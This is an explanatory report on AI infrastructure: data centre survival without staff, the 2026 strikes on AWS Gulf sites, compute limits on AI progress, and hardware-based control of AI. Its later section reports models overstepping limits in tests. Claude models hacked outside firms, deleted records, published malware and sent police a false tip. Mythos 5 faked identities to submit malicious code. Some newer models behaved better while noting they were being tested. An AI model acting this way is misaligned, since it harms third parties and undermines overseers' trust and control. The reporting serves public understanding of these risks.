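If everyone who works in data centres, power systems, fuel supply and chip factories left at once, with all the equipment still switched on, the electricity would run out long before the chips wore out. The times in the table are rough estimates for typical equipment, and individual sites could differ widely.

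| Time | What would happen | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| First hours | Automatic controls keep most grids and data centres running | Estimate |
| Hours to days | Power stations shut down and most grids fail | Estimate; depends on fuel, weather and faults |
| 5 to 15 minutes after the local grid fails | Batteries run out; sites whose generators haven't started go dark | Estimate of usual battery capacity |
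| 1 to 4 days after the local grid fails | Generators run out of fuel, and the remaining chips and cooling stop | Estimate of usual fuel stocks |
| Weeks to years | The few sites with their own lasting power supply lose cooling, electrical equipment and chips | Estimate; chip losses as calculated above |

The second row is the most uncertain. Coal plants would be among the first to stop, because they need a steady flow of fuel from the yard. Gas and hydroelectric plants could run longer, but each plant that shut down would put more strain on the rest. A storm or a fallen tree could then cause a failure that operators would normally contain. Solar farms could not simply take over, since most disconnect automatically when the grid fails.

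Generators would keep a data centre running for a few more days if they started, but those at Google's London site failed to start in October. Cooling can also fail before the power does, which would stop the chips sooner.

A site with its own dam, or with solar panels and large batteries, could run much longer because it wouldn't need fuel deliveries. It would probably run until the first serious fault in its cooling or electrical equipment. Almost everywhere, the model's weights would outlast the power supply. Flash drives can usually hold data for months or years without electricity, and hard disks and magnetic tape can hold it for longer. But a stored copy can't run until something restores power and restarts the machines.

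If only the staff of one data centre left, the grid would still supply electricity, and software could move work away from broken machines. The site might run for weeks or months before a fault occurred that someone on site had to fix. It might then lose capacity gradually or all at once, depending on what broke.

### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres

During the war with Iran, strikes on data centres caused more damage than automatic systems could handle. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. A strike near a third AWS data centre, in Bahrain, damaged that one too. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, calls this the first physical attack on public cloud infrastructure. Like the Google sites that lost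 power in 2026, the AWS sites ran general cloud services.

*Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) reports that the strikes damaged the buildings and their power supply, and that water from firefighting did further harm. At one site, the fire department shut off the mains power and the backup generators, which weren't safe to use, while it put out the fire. 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai* reports that AWS then had to wait for permission to switch the power back on.

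The outage disrupted a dozen core cloud services, The Express Tribune (2026) reports. Companies that depended on these services also had outages, including several large banks, the payment companies Hubpay and Alaan, and the ride-hailing and delivery service Careem, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*.

Some services returned quickly. Tech Newsday's *Drone strikes hit AWS data centres in UAE* reports that Careem was fully operational by 3 March, two days after the strikes. The business news site EnterpriseAM was offline for more than a day before it switched to a backup in another country.

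Repairing the buildings took far longer. AWS first expected recovery to take at least a day, since workers had to repair the cooling and power systems and check that the sites were safe. At the end of April it said the work in the UAE would take several months, and its status page still listed 37 services there as disrupted, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). heise online's *After drone attack* reports that some customers' programs were running normally, but AWS had suspended billing and was urging customers to move elsewhere.

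Firefighters and local authorities handled the immediate danger, while AWS staff worked on the recovery. AWS chief executive Matt Garman said in April that the company had teams working around the clock, according to Stocktwits' *AWS Chief Warns Of Global Economic Drag*. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted an Amazon data centre in Bahrain again, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AWS CEO Remains Bullish on Middle East Despite Drone Strikes*.

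On 15 September, more than six months after the strikes, AWS said it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or in one of its three UAE zones. It was still replacing equipment and promised an update in the coming months. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that most customers had by then resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy. Money did not appear to be the main obstacle, since Amazon planned to invest $220 billion in 2026, mostly in new infrastructure.

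Whether a customer recovered depended largely on where it kept copies of its data. AWS divides each region into at least three zones, which are groups of data centres far enough apart that a fire or a local power cut should affect only one. Yet all the zones in a region lie within 100 kilometres of each other, so a war can damage several at once. This happened in Bahrain, where the damage exceeded what the services were designed to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). A copy in another part of the world was safe from the same attack, but laws that require some data to stay in the country can prevent customers from keeping one there.

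The owner of a trained AI model can protect it cheaply by storing copies of the weights in many regions. If the company lost a data centre, it could still have its model, but with less capacity to serve users. A large training run is more vulnerable because few other sites could take it over.

Stronger buildings would help only to a point. Rachyl Jones reports in *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (2026) that underground bunkers cost about twice as much to build as facilities above ground and are harder to maintain. Some sites already use drones and wheeled robots for security patrols, but these machines don't repair servers.

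Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, expects the Gulf states to keep building AI sites and argues that air defence can protect them. By 6 May, defences had stopped about 95% of the 5,208 drones Iran had launched, though 253 got through. Soliman also recommends backup power and cooling, and spreading computing capacity over several places. The UAE's plans include a single 5-gigawatt AI campus.

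## How far do chips and power limit the speed of AI progress?

The world's supply of AI compute is still more than doubling every year, so shortages have slowed AI progress without stopping it. Companies also get more out of each chip with better software, and AI systems now help write that software. Researchers disagree about whether this could lead to very rapid progress even if the number of chips stayed the same.

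### The tightest limit in 2026

The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI. In 2023, after ChatGPT's success, it grew about sixfold. Growth may have slowed a little further since 2024, but the change is too small to distinguish from chance. It could also reflect a pause between generations of chips, since Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026.

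Epoch AI also tracks several related measures, which grow at different speeds:

| What is growing | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times | Since 2024 |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold so far | 2.6 times | Year to mid-2026 |
| Capacity of those chips to run AI agents | 4.6 times | Year to mid-2026 |
| Computing power of the largest AI data centre | 3.3 times | Since August 2024 |
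| OpenAI's compute | About 4 times | 2023 to 2025 |

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) still limits how many chips the industry can make, so *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses forecasts of HBM shipments to estimate chip production through 2027. Li and Bye found that the compute produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on the best current models, or billions based on cheaper ones. They also warn that slow data centre construction could delay the use of these chips.

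When chip supply grows this fast, even a short installation delay leaves a large share of chips idle. By the end of 2025, companies had bought AI chips equal to about 20 million Nvidia H100s in total. If chips take three months to install, the equivalent of about 16 million H100s was running and a fifth of the total was idle, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If they take six months, the equivalent of only 12 million was running and two fifths was idle. The cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months to install chips in early 2025 but only weeks by the end of the year. Companies may also wait to order chips until their buildings are nearly ready, in which case a slow grid connection delays orders and leaves few chips unused.

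Customers noticed the shortage in 2026. The hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% by May. According to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, Anthropic made its subscribers' usage limits run out faster at busy times, and OpenAI began closing its video generator, Sora, while use of its coding assistant surged.

### Why capacity for agents grew faster

Capacity to run agents can grow faster than computing power because memory speed often matters more than arithmetic when a chip produces text. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through an example with Kimi K2.6, an open model with about 1 trillion weights, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. Each user sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back. If the rack serves B users at once, it needs approximately:

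- time for arithmetic = 1.5 × B milliseconds
- time for reading memory = 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds

Reading the weights 1,000 times, once for each new token, takes most of the 869 milliseconds, and reading each user's key-value cache takes the 0.5 milliseconds per user. The chips can calculate and read at the same time, so the total time is the longer of the two. With 100 users, the arithmetic takes 150 milliseconds and the reading takes 919, so doubling the arithmetic speed would not reduce the total, but doubling the memory speed would halve it. With 2,000 users, the arithmetic takes 3,000 milliseconds and the reading takes 1,869, so faster arithmetic would help.

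These figures assume that the hardware performs perfectly. To match 111 real test runs, the researchers had to assume that chips reach about 65% of their advertised speed for arithmetic but only 30% for memory, partly because the chips spend time passing data to each other. Memory is therefore the limit more often than the example suggests.

Newer chips have improved most in memory and communication speed, which agents need. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that total memory speed was growing 4.1 times a year and arithmetic speed 3.4 times. Its later *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, by Li, estimates capacity for agents using an index that also counts how fast chips communicate. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduces that index. If memory and communication keep improving faster than arithmetic, however, arithmetic will eventually limit agent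 capacity, which can then grow no faster than computing power. Epoch AI expects the 4.6-fold pace to slow.

Demand may be growing faster still. The number of tokens processed by Google, and by the industry overall, has grown about tenfold each year. Epoch AI estimates that all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips at the end of 2025 could have produced 20 billion tokens a second for short requests to a model like Kimi K2.6, but only 500 million for requests of 128,000 tokens, which are typical of demanding agent work. It estimates demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second. The two ranges overlap, and capacity is lowest for long requests, so a shortage is most likely for agents that work with long documents or large programs. But the token counts include both large and small models. If a small model produced most of the extra tokens, the need for compute grew much less than tenfold.

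### How long companies can pay for it

Investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of what the world economy produces. In June, Epoch AI projected that in the third quarter Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would together invest more cash than their operations brought in, according to its overview *AI data centers*. Companies that spend more than they take in have to borrow, sell shares or use their savings, so further growth depends on investors' confidence that AI will pay off.

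The leading developers have so far grown faster than the industry by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI gives an illustration in which they start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's supply triples. Their share then grows by a third a year, and after five years it is:

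20% × (4/3)⁵ ≈ 84%

Soon after that, they could grow only as fast as the total supply. To quadruple that supply every year, the industry would have to more than double its spending annually, even though chips keep getting cheaper for the same performance. If spending started at $1 trillion in 2027 and only doubled each year, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, about 7% of the world's current output. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI greatly speeds up the whole economy.

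AI progress would continue even if spending stopped growing. Companies would still add new chips every year, each generation would be better than the last, and researchers would keep improving the software. But the rapid growth in compute that has driven progress until now would slow.

### Can AI research speed up on the same chips?

Better software can substitute for more chips. If a new training method halves the compute needed for a given result, its developer can train a better model on the same machines. An AI system able to invent such methods could help build a more capable successor, which would invent further methods, and so on. People who expect this cycle to become very fast without more hardware call it a software intelligence explosion.

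AI progress could slow because good ideas may become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and because researchers need compute to test their ideas. A thousand AI researchers might propose a thousand training methods in an hour, but someone has to train models to find out which ones work. The dispute about chips is about this need for experiments.

Economists study such questions with a production function, a formula for how much output a combination of inputs yields. The one used in this debate is:

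Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

Y is the output of research, such as the speed at which training methods improve. K is the compute available for experiments, and L is research labour by people or AI. The weight of compute is a, which lies between 0 and 1, and r measures how well labour and compute can replace each other. At r = 1 they are interchangeable, so enough researchers could make up for having no chips. The lower r is, the less either achieves without the other.

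Suppose that K, L and Y all equal 1 today. If r is negative, L^r gets closer to zero as L grows, and labour's part of the formula disappears. What remains is:

Y = (aK^r)^(1/r) = a^(1/r) × K

Even unlimited labour cannot raise output above this ceiling. With a = 0.5 and today's compute, the ceiling is 2 if r is −1 (0.5⁻¹) and 32 if r is −0.2 (0.5⁻⁵). A year's worth of progress would take at least six months in the first case and at least 11 days in the second.

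| r | Output with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10.4 | 32 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 31.6 | No ceiling |

The second column shows why r is hard to measure. With ten times as much labour, output is between 1.8 and 3.2 for all four values of r, so a company could easily mistake one value for another. The large differences appear only at amounts of labour that nobody has yet observed. The ceiling also depends on a. With r = −0.2, lowering a from 0.5 to 0.3 raises the ceiling from 32 to about 410.

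AI labour also runs on chips. If a company moved half of its research chips from experiments to running AI researchers, K would fall by half, and so would the ceiling. A fixed stock of chips therefore limits both how many AI researchers a company can run and how many experiments they can do.

### Attempts to measure r

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated r from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They collected figures on the companies' research staff, wages and compute, and on the price of renting chips. If compute gets cheaper compared with researchers, a company that wants the most research for its money will use more compute per researcher. The size of this shift shows how easily one can replace the other:

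log(K / L) = constant + σ × log(wage / price of compute)

Here σ, the elasticity of substitution, equals 1 / (1 − r). If σ is above 1, r is positive and there is no ceiling.

The first version of their model gave σ = 2.58 (r ≈ 0.6), which implies that AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. The second version assumed that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest models of the day. Those models have grown so much that the price of one such experiment went up even as compute got cheaper. This version gave σ = −0.10. An elasticity cannot really be negative, so the natural reading is that it is close to zero and that additional researchers achieve almost nothing without additional compute.

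The same companies' records thus support either no ceiling or hardly any speedup, depending on how large an experiment has to be. Both versions of the method rely on few observations, from only four companies, and some of the figures are estimates because the companies do not publish them. They also assume that companies could buy as much compute as they wanted at the going price, which was often untrue during the chip shortage.

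Economists have much more data on how machines and workers replace each other across the whole economy. A 2020 review by Knoblach, Rößler and Zwerschke estimated that σ for the United States is between 0.45 and 0.87. That range gives an r of roughly −1.2 to −0.15 and, with a = 0.5, a ceiling of 1.8 to about 100. If AI research resembles other industries, a ceiling exists, but its height is very uncertain.

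Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought argues in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) that AI research depends less on compute than such figures suggest. The economic studies measure what happens when a firm has somewhat more workers of the usual kind, whereas AI could supply researchers who think faster and have better judgement. They would get more out of each experiment by choosing it well, designing it carefully and stopping it early if it was failing. Many ideas can also be tested on small models, and as training methods improve, the same chips can run more experiments at a given level of capability.

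Davidson also notes that over the past decade, the largest models grew so fast that companies could run fewer and fewer experiments at full size, yet training methods kept improving. If full-size experiments had been the bottleneck, he argues, progress should have slowed. He considers values of r between −0.2 and 0 the most plausible, which would mean that a shortage of compute slows the process only at a late stage.

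This historical argument is good evidence against the strictest version of the bottleneck argument, in which only full-size experiments count. It is weaker evidence about what would happen on fixed hardware, because the compute for smaller experiments grew throughout the period.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) gives a reason to think that this growth in compute mattered. Earlier work had estimated that better methods made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues tested the main innovations on small models, they could explain less than a tenfold gain. Most of the gain they could account for came from the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which today's language models use. The transformer's advantage grows with the amount of compute, so it helps a company with a large data centre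 far more. If compute had stayed at its 2012 level, much of this progress in methods would not have happened.

That still leaves room for rapid progress on today's chips, because companies already have enough compute to benefit from methods that work at large scale. But it makes small experiments less reliable for identifying those methods.

Emberson reports in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, was recently doubling about every month. Growth at that pace would mean a 4,000-fold increase in a year, so it cannot last long, but it could produce the kind of jump in research labour that earlier data lacked. However, spending on agents is a poor measure of useful labour, because an agent can use many tokens and achieve little.

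The results so far don't settle the question. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, scored higher on Epoch AI's capabilities index than the earlier trend predicted. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, say that AI's help with research could speed up progress, but caution that this score is a single data point. Anthropic's spending on compute was also growing about fourfold a year, so even a clear acceleration would not show what AI researchers could do with a fixed number of chips. A better test would give several teams the same number of chips but very different amounts of AI labour, and compare how much each improved a model.

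### Could AI speed up chip production?

If compute does hold back AI research, AI systems might respond by helping to make more chips. An engineer who builds AI models for one of Samsung's American chip factories has argued that they would not help much. The engineer imagines an AI that can do all office work done on a computer, ten times as fast as people. The world's capacity to make advanced chips is growing by about 14% a year, and the engineer estimates that such an AI would raise this to between 16.8% and 18.2% over the next two to three years. That is the meaning of the engineer's claim of "20–30%" faster growth. After three years, output would be only about 8 to 11% higher than without the AI:

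1.168³ / 1.14³ ≈ 1.08 and 1.182³ / 1.14³ ≈ 1.11

The main reason is that factories learn from physical trials. A wafer goes through thousands of steps, by the engineer's count, and a small change at step 50 may cause a defect at step 350. Some defects appear only when a factory makes a thousand wafers a day, and sensors miss others. So engineers have to make real wafers, look for faults, adjust the machines and start again. Each round can take months, and a new production process has usually needed one to two years of this before enough of its chips worked.

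An example shows why faster thinking helps so little here. Suppose, with invented numbers, that making a batch of trial wafers takes three months and studying the results takes one. An AI that studied them instantly would shorten each round from four months to three, so the factory could complete a third more rounds a year. Each batch would still take three months to make, so a more intelligent AI could speed up progress further only by finding a way to need fewer trials.

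A chipmaker waits 12 to 18 months for one of ASML's EUV machines. Assembly takes four to five months, or seven to nine including installation at the chipmaker's factory. ASML's suppliers also need time to grind the optics and expand production. In new buildings, concrete takes about a month to reach full strength. Some tests for slow-developing faults must run for weeks or months.

The engineer doubts that humanoid robots would make much difference. Wafer handling is already automatic, so robots would mainly take over maintenance and repair. A robot that confused two similar seals could ruin a very expensive machine, so factories would test robots for months before relying on them. Meanwhile, colleges can train new technicians in eight weeks to two years, and AI could improve the courses.

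These delays make a sudden jump in chip production within a year or two very unlikely. The growth estimate of 20–30% is much less certain. The engineer is 70–80% confident in the analysis of the bottlenecks but calls the estimate "ultimately a guess", and gives no calculation connecting the two. The argument is also meant to cover the next decade, but the estimate covers only two to three years.

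The engineer also gives inconsistent figures for ASML's output, with about 65 EUV machines a quarter in one place and about 65 a year in another. The yearly figure is close to ASML's capacity for 2026, while the quarterly one would be four times too high. Correcting the error strengthens the engineer's case, because the quarterly figure makes the supply of machines look less limited than it is. The engineer says they would change their mind if ASML went from 65 machines a year to more than 200 within two years. ASML's current plans for 2028 reach only about half of that.

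More seriously, the number of wafers is a poor guide to the supply of AI compute. Total advanced wafer capacity has been growing by about 14% a year, while the computing power of AI chips sold has been growing by 150% a year. Better designs, more memory and a larger share of wafers for AI account for the difference. Raising AI's share of the most advanced wafers from its 2025 level of 12% to 48% would quadruple the number of AI chips without new factories, if memory and packaging makers could keep up.

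AI could contribute to several of these changes. Chip design is largely office work, and existing factories can make the improved chips. Raising the yield, the share of chips that work, also requires no new machines. If a factory raised its yield from 70% to 90%, it would get 29% more working chips from the same wafers. It could not repeat that gain, because yield cannot exceed 100%.

Long waits would delay growth in chip production, but how much it then grows depends on whether ASML, its suppliers and the construction firms can all expand together. A wafer that takes three months to make delays the first chips, but a factory can have thousands of wafers in progress at once. Similarly, a factory takes two to four years to build, but companies could build 50 at the same time if they had the money, workers and machines.

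Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, make a broader case for expecting this growth to speed up. They argue that improvements in software, chip technology and chip production could each feed back into AI progress. Software improves first because it needs no new equipment. Better chip designs take longer, and new factories take longest, especially if AI also has to build the robots to work in them. On this view, a shortage of chips could halt rapid software progress for a few years, until new factories that AI had helped to plan began production.

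## Can an AI act independently while people control its hardware?

AI agents already carry out long tasks on their own, using chips that a company owns and can switch off at any time. But to stop an agent, someone has to notice what it is doing and decide to intervene. Control of the hardware also matters much more for creating a leading model, which takes many thousands of chips, than for running one copy.

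### How long agents can work alone

The research organisation METR measures autonomy of action by comparing AI agents with people. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and has agents attempt the same tasks. Agents usually succeed at the short ones and fail more often as the tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which it should succeed half the time. METR finds it by fitting a curve of this form to the results:

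chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b measures how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent has a 50% chance of success. People who want to rely on an agent need better odds. If b is 0.9, an invented but realistic value, an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours has at least an 80% chance of success only on tasks of about six hours or less.

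In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on METR's newer, harder tasks. The best horizon was about one hour in March 2025. It now doubles about every 3.6 months, which would multiply it by ten in a year if the trend continued:

2^(12 / 3.6) ≈ 10

The trend is more certain than the number of hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a press report that the newest models can do tasks of about a working week, which would be closer to 40 hours. It also notes that METR estimated most of the human times for the new tasks instead of measuring them. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of METR's data, found that an error as large as the usual difference in speed between people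 would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the 27-hour figure anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, though ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had timed more skilled people on the harder tasks.

These horizons apply to tasks whose results METR can check. Agents do worse when success is a matter of judgement. In one new task, METR asked models to design a test of AI ability that its researchers could use. According to Faisal, the staff found none of the designs good enough, although the best model came close and every model had fallen clearly short a year earlier.

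*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar result. Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's time horizons greatly exaggerate what agents can do in practice. He used data that OpenAI and Google published about their own employees' use of AI. At an 80% success rate, he found horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were about nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google, or 33 and 41 times as long. The gap shows that a long horizon on well-defined problems is a poor guide to how long an agent can be useful in an ordinary office. It doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly,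 because the companies' tasks were different.

An unreliable agent can still do harm, because it acts on real systems whether or not it finishes its task.

### Unintended actions on real websites

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a tip about a homicide. "I may have information regarding this case," the model wrote, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), but it had no such information. The police had marked the tip as spam. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites*, both from October.

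Anthropic disclosed this and other cases on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). During tests and internal use, Claude had run commands on an outside server, submitted a sensitive form and obtained data it should have left alone. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency. It described the effects as minimal.

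The company considers four earlier incidents more serious. In tests of hacking ability, Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' computer systems. According to Anthropic's assessment, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. The test runs in these incidents took between about 10 and 34 hours of active work.

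According to Digital Trends, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, recorded 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet in 122 test runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 invented online identities and submitted malicious code to a real software project, where a human reviewer rejected it. The institute found no resulting harm outside the test.

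The institute (AISI) published its own follow-up in October, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Its researchers replayed the case and found that telling Mythos 5 the target was a real, unrelated person did not make an attack less likely. Newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested, so their better behaviour may not carry over fully to real use. Anthropic's separate report on the case, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

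It is debatable how much of this was the models' own doing. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* blames the four hacking incidents on a faulty test set-up. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic took a similar view in July, but now thinks that the models disregarded good evidence that the systems were real, and that they were too willing to risk harm to complete the exercise.

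The British tests support Anthropic's later view because they involved no such error. Researchers had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off their usual safeguards, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. Still, the conditions were unusual, because the models in the hacking tests had instructions to attack something and lacked protections that ordinary customers' versions have. In the four hacking incidents, Anthropic found no sign that Claude had pursued aims of its own, worked with other agents or tried to hide what it had done.

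The models in all these cases depended completely on servers that companies owned or rented. Staff could have ended any run with a command, but the models still took these actions. In the tests that Anthropic believed were offline, nobody knew there was anything to stop. The models' dependence on hardware let people intervene, but it did not restrict what the models did before anyone intervened.

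Restricting access to the outside world would have helped more. Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). This makes the tests safer, but many of the agents that customers pay for need the internet to do their work.

### What one running copy needs

A large model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. The number of AI chips needed to hold it, at 192 gigabytes of memory per chip, is:

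1,000 ÷ 192 ≈ 5.2, so six chips

Six chips together have 1,152 gigabytes of memory, which leaves about 150 for the key-value caches of users' conversations. Operators would normally use a standard eight-chip server, which leaves more than 500 gigabytes free. At 1.8 kilowatts per chip, as in Nvidia's Blackwell racks, the server needs around 14 kilowatts, as much as seven electric kettles.

| Task | Memory for the weights | Hardware | Approximate power |
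|---|---|---|---|
| Run a model with 8 billion weights | 8 GB | A good laptop | Under 0.1 kW |
| Run a model with 32 billion weights | 32 GB | One AI chip or a powerful desktop computer | 0.5 to 2 kW |
| Run a model with 1 trillion weights | 1,000 GB | One eight-chip server | 14 kW |
| Train a model with 1 trillion weights | Several times more than for running it | 100,000 chips for about two and a half weeks | 180,000 kW |

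The last row assumes about 1.3 × 10²⁶ calculations, the figure that follows from Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for a model of this size. An eight-chip server might manage 7 × 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, so on its own it would need:

1.3 × 10²⁶ ÷ (7 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.9 × 10¹⁰ seconds ≈ 590 years

A copy of a leading model on a single server could write software or use websites, but it could not train a successor of its own size from scratch. The server would run out of memory, because training requires storing several extra numbers for each weight. Adjusting an existing model with a small amount of new material takes far fewer resources.

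The difference in scale limits what people can achieve by controlling hardware. Whoever controls the largest data centres strongly influences who can create a leading model and how many copies can run at once. The computers at Colossus 2 can draw as much power as about 65,000 of these servers. But it is harder to keep a model from running on even one server, because a single server is easy to buy or rent and looks like any other.

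The developer of a closed model, such as Claude, keeps the weights on its own or rented machines, so it can withdraw every copy. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Any organisation with a suitable server can run Kimi K2.6, which has about a trillion weights. Qwen3-32B needs only one chip, and Llama 3 8B runs on a laptop. If a developer or a government later decided that one of these models was dangerous, it could remove the official download and forbid the model's use, but it would have no practical way to withdraw the copies people already have.

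Small models are less capable than large ones, so the copies that are hardest to control are usually the least able to do damage. This advantage shrinks with time because the best open models are only months behind the leading closed ones, and better training methods keep making models of a given size more capable. Controls on hardware can delay the spread of a dangerous ability, giving people time to prepare defences.

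### How chips and power give people control

Governments can track chips more easily than ideas or computer files, for reasons that Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues explain in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Outsiders can detect a large data centre from its size, cooling equipment and electricity use. Officials can count a company's chips to estimate roughly what it can train. A seller can refuse to deliver a chip, and the buyer cannot copy one as it could a file. Because only a few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them, a rule for those companies affects the whole world.

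Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, describes control of such bottlenecks as a form of power that doesn't come from military strength. Both companies and states have this power. A cloud provider can decide which developers get scarce chips and on what terms, even when some of those developers compete with its own AI products.

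Researchers can only partly trace who depends on whom in the AI supply chain. Cen and colleagues used an automated search of more than 13,000 public documents to map about 9,700 organisations in it. The map leaves out private deals and is most complete around the large model developers. A regulator with the legal power to demand sales records could learn much more.

The United States has already forced a company to take leading models offline. On Friday 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring non-Americans, including Anthropic's own non-American employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing an unspecified national security concern. Anthropic took both models offline before the weekend, according to Whittaker's *The US government's Anthropic models ban was never about an AI jailbreak* (2026). They returned on 1 July, as Lawfare reported in *The Many Open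 Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

The government used export-control law and did not touch any chips or power lines. This worked because Anthropic had the only official copies and obeyed. If Anthropic had published the weights, it could not have withdrawn them. The case shows that officials can stop a commercial AI service within hours, but not what would happen if the company refused or if someone else had a copy.

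The United States has required licences for exports of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022. It later extended the rules to more chip-making machines and to high-bandwidth memory, but has relaxed them for some older products. In January 2026, the Commerce Department began to consider applications to sell Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, having generally refused them before. Nvidia's best chips and ASML's EUV machines still cannot be sold to China.

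Export controls on chips limit how fast a country can add computing capacity. They have less effect on the capacity it already has, since delivered chips can work for years. A company may also be able to rent chips in another country if the rules cover sales but not remote use. Smugglers can get some chips past the controls, and China makes some of its own.

Export controls also target countries, not AI systems. They do not restrict what an American developer trains at home, and they could not stop an agent misbehaving on an American server. But they show that governments can keep a scarce input from a determined buyer for several years.

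**Power connections.** Data centres need permission to connect to the grid, and some proposals would use this requirement to oversee AI. A company that asked for several hundred megawatts would have to state whether the site was for training or running models, who its main customers were and how staff could shut it down in an emergency. Grid operators aren't qualified to judge AI risks, so a separate safety authority would check the answers. Sites that failed the check could lose their place in the queue or receive power only if the grid operator could interrupt it.

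Electricity companies already do some of this for other reasons. Hydro-Québec, in Canada, puts sites with at least 50 kilowatts of cryptocurrency mining equipment in a special customer category. It can order these customers to cut their demand to 5% of its recent peak on two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. In the European Union, data centres with more than 500 kilowatts of computing equipment have to report their energy use every year. Marciniak explains that Ireland now requires new data centres to provide generation or storage equal to the most power they may draw from the grid. The Irish rule shows that a government can attach demanding conditions to a grid connection, though it has nothing to do with AI safety.

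Such rules would be most useful against large training runs. An order to reduce a one-gigawatt site to 5% of its demand would end any large training run, but the remaining 50 megawatts would still power the cooling and around 3,000 servers, each of which could run its own copy of a trillion-weight model. A site just below Europe's 500-kilowatt threshold could run more than 30 copies. Companies could also avoid rules on grid connections by dividing the work among several smaller sites, or by building their own power stations, unless the rules covered those too.

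### Can people always switch an AI off?

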